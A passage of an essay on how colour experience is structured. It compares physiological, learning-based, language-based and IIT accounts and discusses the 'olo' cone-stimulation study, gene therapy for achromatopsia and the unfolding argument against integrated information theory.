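| Account | New colour words or wordless sorting | Differences between people with equal cones | Stimulating M cones alone | Cones that start working late | Same behaviour, different causal structure |
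|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed physiology | A: neither changes similarity | A: depend on inborn wiring | A: an extreme teal at once | A: normal colours once signals reach the brain | – |
| Learning by looking | B: both change it equally | B: depend on what people have seen | A: an extreme teal at once | B: colour order develops through looking | A: same experience if the same representations guide behaviour |
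| Learning and language | C: words change it more | C: depend partly on vocabulary | A: an extreme teal at once | C: naming helps the order develop | A: same experience if the same representations guide behaviour |
| IIT | – | – | – | – | B: different experience |

IIT has four dashes because nobody can yet calculate how colour experience would change, although the theory predicts that it will change when the relevant causal structure does. The other three accounts make the same prediction about the M cones, because a brain that has learned to order greens from pale to vivid can place an even more vivid green in that order without further learning.

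### New words or wordless sorting

To test whether words have an effect of their own, an experimenter could show two randomly assigned groups the same 20 shades between blue and green. One group would learn an invented word for the bluer half and another for the greener half. The other group would learn the same division by moving each shade to the left or right. Everyone would rate all 190 pairs for similarity before and after this training. At the pace of Kawakita's participants, one person could rate a full set in less than 25 minutes, so the experimenter would not have to pool ratings from different people.

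Training studies have already partly tested this. Özgen and Davies, and later Grandison and colleagues, taught people new colour boundaries, but they measured how well people could tell shades apart, not how similar the shades looked.

The sorting task is hard to keep wordless, since people can silently say "left" and "right". The experimenter could borrow the two side tasks from Winawer's study. The sorting group would rehearse digits while they learn, and the word group would remember a grid of squares. Both groups would need the same feedback and the same number of trials.

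If shades on opposite sides of the boundary came to look less alike in the word group than in the sorting group, this would count against both fixed physiology and wordless learning. An equal change in both groups would count against a special role for words. If nothing changed in either group, the physiological account would gain only a little support, because a few hours of training is far less exposure than a childhood of talking about colour.

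All these results would be reports. People might rate two shades as less alike because the training taught them that the difference matters to the experimenter. Having everyone rehearse digits during the final ratings would reduce silent naming, and testing them again a month later would show whether the effect lasts. If the effect persisted under both conditions, temporary use of the words would be a poor explanation. The change could still be in how people judge the shades rather than how they see them.

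### Vocabulary or cones

Researchers could also look for the effect of words in existing differences between people. For each pair of participants, they would measure how much the two differ in colour naming, cone sensitivities and similarity ratings. If language shapes colour structure, differences in naming should help to predict differences in the ratings even among people with the same cone sensitivities.

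Tests need to control for differences between people's eyes even when everyone has normal colour vision. *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale* (Fong, Doyle and colleagues, 2025) studied five people who all reported normal colour vision, but their ratios of L to M cones in the retinal area studied ranged from 1.6 to 2.1. People can also differ in the wavelength to which a given type of cone is most sensitive, and the lens yellows with age.

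Kawakita's experiment covers half of this comparison. The participants shared a language but had different cones, and the structures of the typical and colour-blind groups hardly matched. Cone differences therefore matter a great deal, although they could work through fixed wiring or by giving the brain different material to learn from. The other half requires comparing people with similar cones and different vocabularies. Moriguchi's study of children does not do this, because the team compared age groups rather than individual vocabularies.

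If vocabulary made no difference in a large and precise study, that would count against the claim about language. A positive result would be harder to interpret. Someone who sees finer differences may learn more colour words, which would be upward organization without downward constraint. Painters may have both an unusual vocabulary and years of practice in looking. People with many colour words might also use more of the rating scale. Only the training experiment, in which participants are randomly assigned to learn the words, could separate these possibilities.

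### A colour from one type of cone

Fong and colleagues gave people a cone signal that no natural light produces. They mapped 1,000 to 2,000 cones in each person's retina and identified each one's type. They then tracked the eye's movements and delivered about 100,000 tiny pulses of laser light per second, aimed only at the M cones. The participant stared at a fixed point and saw a small coloured square to one side, about as wide as a fingertip at arm's length. The team called the colour "olo", after the values 0, 1 and 0 for the L, M and S cones.

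The five participants made 222 matches in all of colours produced in this way. To match olo, they adjusted a light of nearly a single wavelength until it looked the same. They all had to dilute olo with white light first, which means it was more saturated than any colour natural light can produce. The matching lights had wavelengths of 501 to 512 nanometres, which look teal. Participants always rated olo's saturation 4 out of 4, and rated lights of matching hue 2.9 on average. They called olo "teal", "green" or "blue-greenish".

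When the researchers moved each pulse two cones off target, people saw the ordinary colour of the laser. This is good evidence that the effect came from stimulating particular cones. But the team estimates that two-thirds of the light the cones captured went to neighbours of the intended ones. Three of the five participants were also co-authors who knew the purpose of the study, though not which condition they were seeing.

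Mollon denies that olo is a new hue. He describes it as a teal or peacock green, more saturated than the ones people usually see, and suggests that staring at the complementary colour before looking at a blue-green light might produce something similar. The science writer Philip Ball also thinks olo is a kind of green, because the brain interprets the signal within its usual framework.

The physiological account predicts this, since the cells that extract cone ratios respond beyond their normal range. Participants did not need practice or a new word to see where olo belongs among other colours. The result therefore counts against any view on which a colour has a place in phenomenal structure only once someone has learned that colour or its name, but not against the more plausible view that people learn an order of colours and extend it to new ones. If olo had looked unrelated to every other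 colour until people had practised with it, the case for learning would be much stronger.

The matches are also closer to experience than similarity ratings, because people only had to judge whether two squares looked the same. In a further test, participants had to identify the orientation of a red line on an olo background of equal brightness. They did so reliably when the pulses reached the right cones and could only guess when the pulses missed. This shows they could use the colour difference, but it doesn't show how olo relates to the full range of colours. The obvious next step is to collect similarity ratings for olo over several sessions, teaching only some participants a name for it.

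A larger change to the cone signals would separate the accounts better. Other researchers used gene therapy to add a third type of cone to adult squirrel monkeys. The monkeys then distinguished colours as animals with three types do, but they could not describe what they saw. Fong and colleagues propose stimulating some of a person's cones as if they contained a different pigment, which might give a red-green colour-blind person full colour vision or someone else a fourth dimension of colour. If the new distinctions fitted in among the old colours immediately, that would favour fixed wiring. Gradual improvement through looking would favour sensory learning, and faster improvement in people who also learned names for them would support a role for language.

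### Cones that start working late

People with achromatopsia are born without working cones. They see in shades of grey using their rods, the receptors that other people use mainly in dim light, but they hear and use colour words like everyone else. Gene therapy can supply a working copy of the faulty gene. *Safety and Vision Outcomes of Subretinal Gene Therapy Targeting Cone Photoreceptors* reports improvements in vision and no substantial safety concerns in a trial of nine patients.

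Colour vision has improved much less. McKyton, Marks Ohana and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing color following gene augmentation therapy in achromatopsia*, studied four people who had received the treatment in one eye. Standard tests found no colour vision, but the patients consistently said that red objects on dark backgrounds looked different from before. In specially designed tests, they could detect a coloured stimulus with the treated eye but not with the other one. They were slow to find a coloured item among others, and became slower as the number of items grew, whereas people with ordinary colour vision notice a red item among green ones at once.

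One patient described red to McKyton by saying, "it's like it's on a different level from the screen" (quoted in Drug Discovery News). The patient had heard about red for years, but the new sensation did not match other people's descriptions of it. Knowing from words that red is close to pink does not seem enough to arrange new colour sensations, at least when the signals are as weak as these may have been.

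Restored cones did not bring ordinary colours, which seems to count against the fixed-physiology account, but too few cones may have recovered, or they may have responded too weakly. McKyton and colleagues discuss obstacles in both the retina and the cortex. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that testing took place one to three years after treatment and found little sign that the brain was adapting to process colour. This counts against the view that colour structure develops through looking alone, though perhaps that learning has to happen early in life.

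Results also vary between patients. *Gene Therapy for Achromatopsia* describes a trial in which 6 of 23 patients (11 adults and 12 children) had a positive response in colour vision. *A demonstration of cone function plasticity after gene therapy in achromatopsia* reports strong evidence of new cone signals in the visual cortex in two of four children aged 10 to 15. Cone signals can therefore reach the cortex for the first time at that age, but this does not show that red has come to look closer to pink than to blue.

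Fong's participants placed olo among familiar colours at once, whereas McKyton's patients did not do so with the red they saw after treatment. Fong's participants had used all three types of cone throughout their lives and McKyton's patients had not, so the contrast fits the idea that early visual experience organises colour. The contrast would be stronger evidence if researchers first confirmed that the treated cones send strong and distinct signals. They could then collect similarity ratings from the treated eye over several years and teach only some of the patients names for the colours they see with it. Detection with one eye but not the other shows that colour information is available to the patient, but the only evidence of what the colour looks like is the patient's description.

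### The same behaviour from a different structure

IIT is the only account in the table that predicts different experiences in two systems that behave identically. Doerig, Schurger and colleagues use this prediction against IIT in *The Unfolding Argument* (2019). They compare recurrent networks, in which signals can return to the units they came from, with feedforward networks, in which signals only move onward. According to IIT, Φ is above zero in recurrent networks and zero in feedforward ones, so feedforward networks cannot be conscious.

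Suppose a device has to report whether a light has flashed an odd or an even number of times. One unit can do it by feeding its state back to itself and changing that state with every flash. An engineer can "unfold" the loop for ten flashes by building ten copies of the unit, each of which passes its state to the next. Both devices give the same answers, but only the first contains a loop. The argument then goes as follows:

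1. Scientists study consciousness through physical measurements based on people's reports.
2. For any recurrent network there is a feedforward one that turns the same inputs into the same outputs, and the reverse.
3. No experiment can tell two such systems apart without measuring what happens inside them.
4. Researchers cannot assume in advance that a certain kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because that is what they are trying to find out.
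5. If a supporter of IIT accepts that the feedforward system can be conscious, the theory is false. If she denies it, nobody can test her claim.

Doerig and his co-authors imagine a surgeon replacing the parts of a brain that process sound with a feedforward implant. The implant sends the rest of the brain the same signals as before, so the patient still says that she enjoys the sound of the rain. Integrated information theory implies that her experience of the rain has changed, but nothing she says or does could reveal it.

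Φ can also rise without any change in behaviour. Doerig and colleagues show how to insert a device with a very high Φ into a feedforward network, then add a component that undoes the device's effect on the signal. They also argue that a system could report seeing a cat while, according to IIT, it experiences the smell of ham. By the same reasoning, a system could rate red as close to pink while, according to IIT, its experiences have a quite different structure.

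Engineers have built recurrent and feedforward systems for the same task, including two that play Atari games at a superhuman level. But similar scores don't mean that the two systems behave identically, and nobody has unfolded a human brain into a feedforward equivalent, so the comparison is mostly mathematical. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) describes a calculation in which a standard computer simulates a simple integrated system, yet the cause-effect structures of the two differ fundamentally. The calculation shows that the two systems differ under IIT, but it doesn't show that their experiences differ.

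Defenders of IIT accept that systems can behave alike without having the same experience. In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch argue that a computer simulating a brain lacks the brain's causal powers, just as a computer simulating a giant star does not bend the space around it. SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020) summarises a published defence of IIT, which objects that the unfolding argument treats consciousness as if it were a matter of inputs and outputs. The defence also holds that researchers comparing a person with a machine may use what they know about the inside of a human brain. On this approach, they test IIT on people, who can report their experiences, and then extend it to other systems.

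Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, reply that IIT separates experience from everything measurable. If experience can vary without affecting what people say, their reports of it can't be trusted. But IIT takes its starting principles from those reports, so accepting the theory would undermine the reasons for it.

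The fourth premise is the weakest part of the original argument. Researchers can use a brain measure in a test without assuming that it indicates consciousness, provided they first check it against people's reports. But this only partly defends IIT, because causal structure and function normally vary together in people. Doerig and colleagues think awake brains have a high Φ because a brain that has to fit inside a skull benefits from integrating information efficiently. Evidence that Φ falls in deep sleep would then fit either view. Their own position has the same difficulty with the implant, since the patient would praise the rain whether or not her experience had changed.

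Constructive accounts face a milder version of the problem if they rely on internal representations. A researcher could add one layer to a network to scramble the distances between colours and a second layer to restore them. The network would give the same similarity ratings, but the scrambled layer would not place red near pink. Paßler and Doerig's condition helps because it counts only structures that later processing uses in a way that preserves them. Kawakita's comparisons avoid the problem by using only ratings, but they cannot detect a difference in experience that leaves the ratings unchanged.

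Changing the wiring within one person's brain is a more practical test of IIT. Grasso and colleagues predict that damage to part of the visual cortex should leave a blind patch and also warp the space the person experiences around it. Supporters and critics of IIT are testing this together in a project called INTREPID. If people with such damage judged distances around the patch normally, that would count against IIT's account of space. Warping would be weaker evidence for that account, because the damage also changes activity in the surviving cells, and a rival theory could attribute the warping to that change.

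IIT makes a more distinctive prediction about silent neurons. On this theory, a silent neuron that could fire still contributes to experience, so making it unable to fire should change how space looks. The paper gives the outcomes the other way round, apparently by mistake, since its own premise is that inactive units can still make a difference. A theory on which only activity matters predicts no change. The authors write that changing the structure should change experience even when activity and behaviour are "held comparable", but that behaviour cannot include people's descriptions of what they see. If those descriptions also stayed the same, the unfolding argument would apply again.
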